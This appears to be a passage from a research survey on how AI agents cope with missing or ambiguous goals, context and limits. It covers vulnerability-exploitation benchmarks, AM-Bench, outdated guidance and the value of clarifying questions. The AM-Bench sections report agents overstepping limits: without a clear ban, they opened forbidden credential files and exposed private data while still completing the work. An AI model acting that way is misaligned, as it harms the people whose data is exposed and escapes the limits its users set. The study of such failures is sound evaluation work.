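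The descriptions in the third and fourth groups contain a clear but false statement, such as the name of the wrong function, so they are not incomplete in the sense used so far. In 27 tasks of the second group, the description could refer to either the intended flaw or another one.

When neither the description nor the repair matched the intended flaw, the agent triggered that flaw about a third of the time, compared with 86% when the auditors found no problem. At level 1, the agent had no good way to notice the error because it never saw the crash record. An agent at level 2 could compare the crash record with the description and see that they disagreed.

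Of the 70 passes in this group, 28 triggered some other flaw. These still counted as passes because the repaired version also fixed that flaw. An agent that reads a wrong description and triggers the flaw it describes has done what it was told, so I would count many of these cases as errors in the task, not in the agent's work.

This evidence is weak because the groups may differ in difficulty for other reasons and the results come from one run of one model. Ding and Wu had two reviewers recheck 90 of the tasks on which the model's two judgments agreed, and they changed only two labels. But nobody independently checked the judgments about which flaw each input triggered. GLM-5.3 also didn't attempt the tasks without a description, so the run doesn't show whether a wrong description is worse than none.

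### With and without the published description

The simplest tests compare how agents perform with a vulnerability's published description (the one-day condition) and without it (the zero-day condition). In an early example, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) reported that a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 vulnerabilities with the description and 7% without it. The eight open-source models tested exploited none.

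A year later, the effect looked much smaller and less consistent. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) ran three agents with GPT-4o on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. How much the vulnerability description helped is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the best agent. In the introduction, it succeeds on 13% with the description in five attempts, while in the results section the best rates are 13% without the description and 25% with it.

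One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description when it had five attempts. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and concluded that, without the description, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the published one. In their example, the description of a payroll system's flaw concerns one page, but AutoGPT got in through an easier flaw in the login form. However, the paper lists AutoGPT as having the description in that run, so the example shows that easier flaws existed but not that withholding the description helped.

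Scoring explains part of the difference between the two studies. In CVE-Bench, an agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading a secret table or logging in as the administrator, and it can use any flaw to do so. According to Zhu and colleagues, the earlier study checked for only one kind of attack per vulnerability, so an agent without the description had to guess which attack would count. The studies also used different targets and agents. The earlier study tested only 15 vulnerabilities, although its fall from 13 successes to 1 is too big to be luck.

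The zero-day agents in CVE-Bench were also told more than the name suggests. Of the 40 applications, 24 have a login page, and the standard instructions include the administrator's user name and the user name and password of an ordinary account. The agents had no description of the vulnerability but could log in, so their results don't show how much worse agents do without an account.

A newer comparison shows that the value of the description depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simple agent with four open models 16 times on each task in a revised version of the same benchmark. The table gives the single-attempt success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

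| Model | One attempt, no description | One attempt, description | 16 attempts, no description | 16 attempts, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| **Average** | **14.9%** | **18.9%** | **16.9%** | **30.6%** |

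The description raised the agent's success rate by an average of 4 percentage points in a single attempt and almost 14 over 16 attempts. Without the description, the agent solved nearly the same few tasks every time, so repeating the attempt hardly helped. The description gave it some chance on other tasks, and it eventually solved several of them. Whether the description appears to matter in a study could therefore depend on how many attempts each agent gets.

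How much the description helps also depends on the agent's design. Fan and colleagues tested a team of agents in which each member specialises in one kind of attack. With four attempts per task, the description raised the team's average from 23.8% to 28.1% and the simple agent's from 16.6% to 27.0%. The team gained less because it already did better without the description.

Fan and colleagues built a system that learns from failure. After each failed attempt, a model analyzes what went wrong and rewrites the agent's instructions, skills and other parts before the next attempt. With at most 16 attempts and no description, this system solved 30.6% of the tasks on average, the same share as the simple agent solved with the description. So an agent that learns from its failures can sometimes make up for missing information, at least where failed attempts do little harm. On a test copy they take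 only time and computing, but on a live system each one could cause damage or alert the people who run it.

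## Removing goals, context or limits from ordinary tasks

The security tests mostly withheld facts about a target. In everyday work, people also forget to say what result they want, which files to use or what the agent must leave alone. For AM-Bench (October 2026), Huang and colleagues removed each of these details in turn from 48 ordinary tasks, such as writing a sales report, transcribing audio, scheduling meetings, repairing a Python installation and setting folder permissions.

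### How AM-Bench works

Each task has seven versions. One contains all the information. In each of the other six, either the goal, the context or the limits are ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions, and Huang and colleagues reviewed them. They then tested five models in each of four harnesses, with three runs per version, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each kind of version. Runs could last up to 300 seconds, and agents that asked a question got no reply.

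The agent uses tools built for the task. Some are the right ones to use, some lead to the wrong source or result, and some open material that the full instructions forbid, such as files with login credentials. A program then checks the output and the log of tool calls. The agent completes the task if it produces the right output and carries out certain required steps, and it complies if it opens nothing forbidden. The program scores every run against the full instructions, whichever version the agent received.

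In the full version of the simplest task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." An agent could reasonably submit a word count or a short description, but only the line count passes. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and lists the forbidden material, but omits what to do with the file.

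All three versions of the sales-report task ask for the same report but give the agent different amounts of context. The full version identifies the authoritative source and includes an example of the finished summary. In the ambiguous version, the agent has to work out which available source to use. The missing version also leaves out the tool for submitting the report and the names of the output files.

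The table shows averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness. Tokens are the units in which models read and write text, so the number used is a rough measure of effort.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
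| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

In each incomplete version, success fell on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so a few unusual tasks can't explain the drops.

### Unclear goals stop the work

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly failed by not finishing. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with the task incomplete and no limit broken. Huang and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness called a tool that served some other goal in 73% of runs when its goal was ambiguous, compared with 5% when it had full information. When the goal was missing, it did not take the final action in 72% of runs.

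Some of those agents had stopped to ask what to do, and most of these runs counted as failures because nobody replied. This makes the results look worse than they would with a person available, but it explains only a small part of the drop. Agents asked in 32% of runs with a missing goal and 13% of runs with an ambiguous one. When they didn't ask, they still succeeded in only about 16% and 27% of runs, respectively.

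Surprisingly, some agents succeeded without a goal. The instructions for drafting these versions called for removing clues from both the request and the tools, but some probably remained, such as a tool name that suggests the result.

### Unclear context makes agents search

Agents used the most tokens when the context was ambiguous, 69% more than with full information. The median run rose from 74,000 tokens to 110,000, while the 90th percentile rose from 195,000 to 401,000, so a minority of very long runs caused much of the increase. GLM-5.3 in Codex consulted a misleading source in 75% of its runs with ambiguous context. On a subset of tasks with complete records, it still completed the task in 30 of the 61 runs in which it had consulted such a source.

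The drop in success is about as large when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. Among the remaining runs, success is 79% with full information, 31% with ambiguous context and 21% with missing context. Timeouts were a possible explanation because an agent that has to search needs longer, and 9.5% of runs with ambiguous context hit the limit, compared with 3.9% with full information.

A more serious problem is how completion is judged. In the sales-report task, the version with ambiguous context also drops the example of the finished summary, which is unrelated to the choice of source. An agent could find the right figures and still fail because it submitted them in the wrong form or skipped a step listed only in the full request. In one recorded run of another task, GPT-5.6 Sol's output passed every check, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had not listed the available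 tools and had called an extra dashboard tool.

When context was missing, roughly 70% of GLM-5.3's runs in Codex respected the limits but still counted as incomplete, while its output failed the checks in only 25% of runs. The two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but many of the incomplete runs seem to have produced an acceptable output and failed on procedure. A user who only wanted the report might have been satisfied with them. The extra searching is therefore a firmer finding than the size of the drop in success.

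### Unclear limits and an invitation to break them

When instructions left out limits, agents completed the work about as often as with full information, but every time they finished, they broke at least one intended limit. In 77.5% of the 2,880 runs, the agent finished and broke a limit, and in another 17.8% it broke a limit without finishing.

The wording of the tasks explains much of this result. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The descriptions of the tools that open them also warn that the material is private or privileged and that the agent doesn't need it. The version with missing limits removes the ban and the warnings, and adds a sentence that suggests opening the validation packet: "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation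 material that appears useful."

The drafting instructions allowed this kind of sentence in general, so it may appear in many of the 48 tasks. The 0.0% result is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave when they are told nothing about limits. The published example changes the ban, the warnings and the invitation at once. A better test of whether agents avoid private material on their own would remove only the ban and keep the warnings.

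The ambiguous version also encourages agents to break the limits, though less strongly. It tells the agent not to retrieve material that clearly contains secrets, but the description of one forbidden tool presents it as the way to complete the final submission. Agents respected the limits in 47% of runs, and in many of the other runs their reading of the request was defensible.

Completion rates barely changed when limits were ambiguous or missing (72.3% and 77.5%, against 77.0% with full information), so a person who checked only whether the work was done would not notice that agents had broken the limits. With full information, agents complied in 98.7% of runs, even though the forbidden tools were available. On 33 tasks where both kinds of forbidden tool were available in every version, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in 0 of 99 runs with full information, 56 of 99 with ambiguous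 limits and 98 of 99 with missing limits. A clear ban and accurate tool descriptions seem to be enough to make agents comply in tasks like these, where nobody is trying to trick them.

### Missing information compared with ambiguous information

Success was lower with missing information than with ambiguous information, by 12.5 percentage points for goals, 8.4 for context and 33.7 for limits, although the invitation inflates the last figure. It was still lower for all three when timed-out runs were excluded. However, agents in the NullClaw harness did 6.7 points better with missing context than with ambiguous context.

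Some of this difference comes from how the tasks were designed. The missing versions tend to remove more, as in the sales-report task, where the agent loses the submission tool and file names as well as the source. The results show that these particular edits did more damage, but not that missing information is worse in general.

When goals were missing, the median run also used fewer tokens (58,000) than with full information, because many agents gave up early. Of the runs below that median, 99% were unfinished, so low token use doesn't show that an agent handled a vague request well.

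Agents asked about the goal in 32% of runs when it was missing and 13% when it was ambiguous. The difference was small for context (16% against 12%) and negligible for limits (5% against 6%). This fits the earlier point that some gaps are harder to notice than others. If someone can answer the agent's questions, leaving out the goal could do less harm than stating it vaguely.

### What replies might have recovered

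Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. They took every run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. For each run, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}=(1-C)\,J+C\,F,$$

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the share of the three matching full-information runs that succeeded. If an agent asked a question and failed, but the same system succeeded in two of its three runs with full information, the failure counts as two thirds of a success.

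For every 100 runs with a missing goal, agents asked questions in about 32, and about 30 of those 32 failed. The same systems succeeded on those tasks about 80% of the time with full information, so replies to their questions would turn about 24 of the 30 failures into successes. Adding these to the 12.5% success rate without replies gives an estimated success rate of 36.6%.

| Version | Runs in which the agent asked | Observed success | Estimated success |
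|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

By this estimate, a missing goal does less damage than an ambiguous one because more agents asked about the missing goal. Answering agents' questions would barely help when limits are missing, because so few agents asked about them.

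The estimate is generous in some ways. It assumes that the person supplies everything missing, even if the agent asked about only one detail, and that the agent then works as if it had known everything from the start. It also leaves out any limit the agent broke before asking, so a question about permission would still count as a rescue if the agent had already opened the payroll folder.

In another way, the estimate is too low, because it does not count questions that agents might have asked if they had expected an answer. For example, Huang and colleagues ran Codex in its non-interactive mode, which may have discouraged questions. The estimate is best read as a rough guide to where questions could help. Experiments with a simulated user, like those of Pu and colleagues, measure the effect of asking questions directly.

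### Which systems did best

The systems that did best with full information often did not do best without it. The next table averages each model's results over the four harnesses and each harness's results over the five models. All columns after the first cover the six incomplete versions.

| | Success, full information | Success, incomplete | At least one success in three | Three successes in three | Asked |
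|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Codex | 81.0% | 22.2% | 36.1% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| NanoBot | 79.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
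| NullClaw | 76.1% | 19.9% | 28.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenClaw | 69.2% | 20.7% | 32.4% | 10.0% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models came first and second with full information and fourth and fifth without it. The time limit can't explain this drop, because they almost never reached it. The limit does affect the comparison between the two DeepSeek models, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of time on 17.5% of its runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 0.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A longer limit might close the gap between them.

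Systems also rank differently when measured by consistency. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest average success rate, but GLM-5.3 more often succeeded in all three runs. Agents in Codex were more likely than agents in NullClaw to solve a task in at least one run, but less likely to solve it in all three.

These averages are a poor guide to how a particular model will perform in a particular harness. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest score of all 20 combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.9% in the same harness. Small differences between harnesses are also unreliable. Codex beat OpenClaw by 1.5 points on average, but it did better on only 24 of the 48 tasks, and OpenClaw did better on 19. The finding that a ranking under full information may not hold under incomplete information is much more reliable than any particular ranking.

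Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. This higher rate would move NullClaw from slightly behind Codex to clearly ahead on the clarification estimate (36.0% against 29.6%). The harness affected some models more than others. In NullClaw, the DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 asked in 32% to 47% of runs, while the two GPT models asked in about 10%. Among the other three harnesses, the rate depends more on the model than on the harness. NullClaw's agents also asked more often when nothing was missing, so some of the extra questions were unnecessary.

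### Instructions with missing or outdated steps

In four of AM-Bench's six incomplete versions, the goal was clear but the context or the limits were not. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with a benchmark called MIRAGE, which always gave the agent a clear goal and varied only a guide to reaching it. The guide could leave out steps, describe them vaguely, contain errors, or be out of date because the surroundings had changed, but every task was still solvable. The tasks were finding the way around a village, cooking a dish, playing a dungeon game and using websites.

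The table shows the success rates of GPT-4.1 mini and of human players in the three simulated settings. Fu and colleagues did not test every kind of flaw in every setting.

| | Good guide | Steps or facts missing | Vague | Outdated | Wrong | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village, GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | – | – | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| Village, people | 96% | – | – | 78% | 72% | 44% |
| Cooking, GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 96% | 94% | 91% | – | – |
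| Cooking, people | 89% | 78% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Game, GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 48% | 52% | 42% | 12% | 16% |
| Game, people | 61% | 67% | 83% | 78% | 44% | 33% |

The drop in performance varied widely by setting. GPT-4.1 mini lost almost nothing in the cooking task, where it could find the missing ingredient locations by visiting the shop and the farm, but it lost 22 points in the game. The human scores are rough, since only five people took part and all the game percentages are consistent with 18 attempts. Still, they suggest that people were less likely to follow a bad guide blindly.

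GPT-4o's success rate fell much more on websites. On a copy of Reddit, it finished 87% of the tasks with a complete guide, 37% with one step missing, and 11% with no guide. On the other three sites, a guide with a missing step also worked better than no guide, though on one of them by less than four points. When Fu and colleagues removed half the steps from a Reddit guide, agents sometimes did worse than with no guide.

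In one failure, the guide told the agent to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent went to the shop and saw corn for sale, but decided not to buy it because the guide said that corn came from the farm.

Warning the agent that the guide might be flawed raised success from 48% to 60% in one cooking test with unreliable supplies, but with an accurate guide it lowered success from 65% to 58%, because the agent began to doubt correct instructions. The models in MIRAGE are several generations old, and the absolute scores would surely be higher today.

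Outdated guidance still misleads newer coding agents, though. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines the files developers keep in a project to tell agents how it works. When a file gave an outdated command for running the tests, agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. An outdated line about where certain files were stored misled them in 55 of 80 runs. In another case, agents ignored an outdated location in all 84 runs because they found the right file within two calls.

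In these runs, a missing fact did much less harm than a false one. When the researchers deleted the outdated line, agents used the old test command in only 1 of 80 runs. They used the old folder in 20 of 80, and in those 20 they guessed the location from the structure of the code. Agents also used the old folder more often when the request was vague. They did so in 39 of 40 runs with a vague bug report, compared with 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function.

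The agent's own memory can go out of date in the same way. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had experience from earlier work that was no longer correct. They succeeded 46% of the time when the documentation was complete and 23% when it wasn't. Placing an instruction to search the documentation next to the request made every agent search, but they still succeeded only 25% of the time when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling the agents to read back what they had stored and fix any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but it took at least twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience needed. Checking the result can therefore recover information that no document contains, if the agent can see the result and recognize a mistake.

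### Research questions with a detail left out

Agents that write research reports get no such feedback, because a report that answers the wrong question doesn't produce an error. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these deep research agents, which search the web and scientific literature over many steps and write a long answer with sources.

To find out what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected the questions that three junior researchers asked such an agent over two weeks. The researchers rewrote a question when the answer was unsatisfactory, and in 176 of 203 cases the final version contained information that the original lacked. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or a population (45% of these cases), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Three people are a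 small sample, but their omissions are real, unlike those in AM-Bench.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks. A model judged how well each answer met the needs of the original question. The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
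| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 52.4 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
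| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 39.1 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |

Removing one detail lowered the score by 14 to 23 points on ResearchQA and by less on the other two benchmarks. These differences are approximate because not every question contained every kind of detail. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less than removing other kinds of detail.

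One example question was about the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was not mentioned, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. In another example, however, replacing "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with general terms raised the score from 59 to 84, because the agent covered the original materials anyway.

The lung-bleeding answer was arguably fair, given the question the agent received. Removing the scope often leaves a clear but broader question, and Pu and colleagues treat that kind of change as a new task and exclude it. The drop measures how far the answer is from what the person wanted, and the agent could have avoided only part of that drop by noticing that information was missing.

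Wen and colleagues report that stronger agents generally lose more points when all the details are missing. This was true on ResearchQA, where Tongyi-DR lost 51 points and GPT-5.4 lost 40, but the order reversed on ScholarQA-Bench, where the strongest agent lost the least. The three agents lost nearly the same share of their scores on ResearchQA (60% to 65%), so much of the pattern may be because agents with higher scores have more points to lose.

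Agents rarely asked for the missing details. When goals, context and limits were all removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%. On ResearchQA and ScholarQA-Bench, at least 73% of the answers to these prompts showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. As in AM-Bench, asking probably lowered the score, because a question to the user contains little of what the judge gave credit for. If the judge gave such replies a zero, they would account for roughly a quarter of GPT-5.4's drop in score on ResearchQA.

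Vaguer questions did not lead to more fabrication among claims that cite a source. When all details were removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claim went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues could check this for only two agents on two benchmarks, and the measure leaves out claims without a citation. Even when the question was complete, about half of DR Tulu's citations failed to support its claims. An answer to the wrong question can also have sources just as good as an answer to the right one, so readers won't discover the mismatch by checking the citations.

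## When a question is worth its cost

In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in fewer than a third of the runs with incomplete instructions, whichever kind of detail was missing. Not asking may have been reasonable in some of the other runs, because a question takes a person's time and the answer doesn't always change the result. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, worked out how to weigh the benefit of information against the burden of getting it, and researchers now apply their idea to agents.

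### The rule

Suppose an agent lacks a fact and can either go ahead or ask a person first. The choice depends on five quantities:

- $p_0$, the chance of success if the agent goes ahead without the answer;
- $p_1$, the chance of success with a useful answer;
- $a$, the chance that the question brings a useful answer, meaning that the person replies, knows the fact and gets it right;
- $V$, the value of success;
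- $c$, the cost of the question, including the time to read and answer it, the interruption and any delay, in the same unit as $V$.

If the agent goes ahead, it can expect $p_0V$. If it asks, it pays $c$. With probability $a$ it gets a useful answer and succeeds with probability $p_1$, and otherwise it goes ahead as before. Asking is therefore worth

$$a\,p_1V+(1-a)\,p_0V-c.$$

Subtracting $p_0V$ gives the advantage of asking over going ahead, which is positive when

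$$a\,(p_1-p_0)\,V>c.$$

An agent should ask a question when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The expected benefit is the chance of getting a useful answer, times how much that answer would raise the chance of success, times the value of success. This assumes that a useless reply leaves the agent no worse off, which is false if the person confidently gives a wrong answer.

### Asking for a login token

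Suppose an agent can ask for a login token, a success is worth 100 and a question costs 20. The table applies the rule to this case, using the success rates of OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 in the login experiment: 67% with a token, 50% when it had to log in itself and 8% with no help.

| Without the token, the agent | Chance of a useful answer | Gain in success | Worth of the question | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
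| has no help | 100% | 59 points | 59 | Yes |
| can log in itself | 100% | 17 points | 17 | No |
| has no help | 30% | 59 points | 17.7 | No |

An agent with no help should ask if it expects a useful answer more than about 34% of the time (20 divided by 59). The result for the agent that can log in itself is much closer to break-even. It depends on a difference of two cases out of 12. If success were worth 120, the question would be worth 20.4 and this agent should ask.

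An agent that asks for a token must already have realised that the test needs a login. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested without help may have failed mainly because they missed this. If so, an agent that knows enough to ask could log in by itself about half the time, and the gain from asking is 17 rather than 59. The gain would be 59 only for an agent that doesn't realise it needs to log in, and that agent wouldn't ask for a token.

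### When a wrong guess does lasting harm

So far, a failed attempt has meant only a missed success. Suppose the agent that can log in itself is working on a live system, and there is a 5% chance that its attempts lock out the administrator and cause damage of 200. A token would avoid this expected loss of 10. The question is now worth 27, so the agent should ask.

If the damage were 2,000, the expected loss would be 100, and going ahead without a token would be worth 50 − 100 = −50. Stopping is worth 0, so the agent should stop if no answer comes. With a token the job is worth 67, so a certain answer is worth 67 − 0 = 67, not the 67 − (−50) = 117 it would be worth if the agent's only alternative were to go ahead without a token.

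The general rule therefore compares asking with the best thing the agent could do without the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the value of a question $q$ in a form equivalent to

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_d \mathbb{E}[U\mid d,y]\;-\;\max_d \mathbb{E}[U\mid d],$$

where $y$ is a possible reply, $d$ is something the agent could do, and $U$ is the value of the result. The agent asks the question with the largest value after subtracting its cost, provided that the remainder is positive. Before costs, the value can't be negative for an agent with accurate beliefs, because such an agent can always ignore the reply.

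An agent that follows this rule asks more questions when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested an agent on two guessing games with the same penalty per question, but a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. In the diagnosis game, their agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

Questions are less useful when a person can easily correct the result. If a manager will read a draft report anyway, the draft may prompt them to supply the missing detail as well as a question would. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that takes this into account. They tested it on ambiguous factual queries, with and without a simulated user who corrected wrong answers. With a small Llama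 model, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were available.

### Why the rule is hard to follow

To apply the rule, an agent first has to notice that it lacks information that matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or blending candy. A person or simulated user knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others, such as a similar deadline for another vehicle, look just as important but don't affect it. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that only looked important. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only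 37% of the facts that mattered.

A fact can have a large effect on the result and still not be worth asking about. In the candy task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent would lose nothing by not knowing it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it has some value.

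The worth of a question also depends on what else the agent knows. Tang and colleagues measure it by the loss the safest plan could still incur if the agent doesn't know the answer. In a task about shared rides, not knowing one vehicle's deadline could cause a 35% loss if the agent knew only the records, but less than 1% if it knew all the other hidden facts. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself, but could cause a 14% loss once the agent knew the other facts. An agent that rates each question separately would misjudge the worth of both.

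The agent also has to estimate its own chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. An answer could raise a 22% chance of success by up to 78 percentage points, but an agent that estimates its chance at 77% will expect a gain of at most 23. With the values from the login example, that agent would ask only if it expected a useful answer at least 87% of the time.

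Agents are better at ranking tasks by how likely they are to succeed than at estimating the probability of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) both report that models are overconfident but can partly distinguish the tasks they will complete from those they won't. The ranking helps an agent with ten tasks decide which to ask about first, but not whether a question is worth 20 minutes of someone's time. Training may help, since *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the outcomes of past attempts made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of success or failure.

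More reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask questions, it asked very few at any reasoning setting above "low". They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to work on its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

### Which question to ask

The agent must also choose a question that separates the possibilities still open. Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report and finds four spreadsheets, a draft and a final version in the finance folder and another draft and final version in the sales folder. It considers all four equally likely to be the right one. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

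$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and four equally likely files give two bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the reply minus the average entropy after it.

| Question | Information gain |
|---|---|
| "Which of these four files should I use?" | 2 bits |
| "Is it in the finance folder or the sales folder?" | 1 bit |
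| "Is it the final version in the finance folder?" | 0.81 bits |
| "Is it a spreadsheet?" | 0 bits |

The 0.81 bits comes from averaging over the two possible replies. A "yes" (one chance in four) leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" (three in four) leaves three equally likely files, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The weighted average is 1.19 bits, 0.81 less than the original 2 bits.

The best yes-or-no question changes if the files are not equally likely. If the agent assigns a 70% probability to the final version in the finance folder and 10% to each of the other three files, asking about that file gains 0.88 bits, while asking about the folder gains only 0.72.

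Information gain doesn't account for what the agent will do with the answer. If each draft contains the same March figures as the final version beside it, asking "draft or final?" gains one bit but doesn't change the report. Asking "finance or sales?" also gains one bit, and the answer determines which figures to use. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, when users could not correct the answer, both were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

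### A separate model that asks the questions

Information gain is still useful for training because it scores each question before the task ends. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small model, called a clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. (They are a different group from the Deng and colleagues who studied penetration testing.) After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes one question for the user or decides that none is needed.

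Computing the information gain exactly would mean considering every goal the user might have. During training, though, the researchers know the user's true goal, so they measure how much the reply raises the probability that the model gives to it:

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^*\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^*\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $G^*$ is the text of the true goal, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the reply. If the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is zero. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average of this reward over all goals and replies, without the division by $L$, equals the information gain.

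In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange revealed nothing new and received a reward of −0.05. Asking about the payment method revealed the gift card number and received +0.65, which means that each token of the goal became almost twice as likely on average. That reward may be large partly because the card number is a long string that nobody could guess. Revealing such a string raises the average more than revealing a single word like "gray", even if the color matters just as much to the customer.

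The original simulated user revealed the next part of its goal whenever the clarifier asked something like "Anything else?", so the clarifier learned to keep asking that. Deng, Li and colleagues instead trained the clarifier with a stricter simulated user that answers only specific questions, then tested it with the original one.

The clarifier was trained on retail tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests, and tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. When a larger model without this training asked the questions, it asked 2.6 per task, and the success rate fell slightly, from 23.6% to 23.0%. So questions can do harm in practice, even though a perfect reasoner could ignore the replies.

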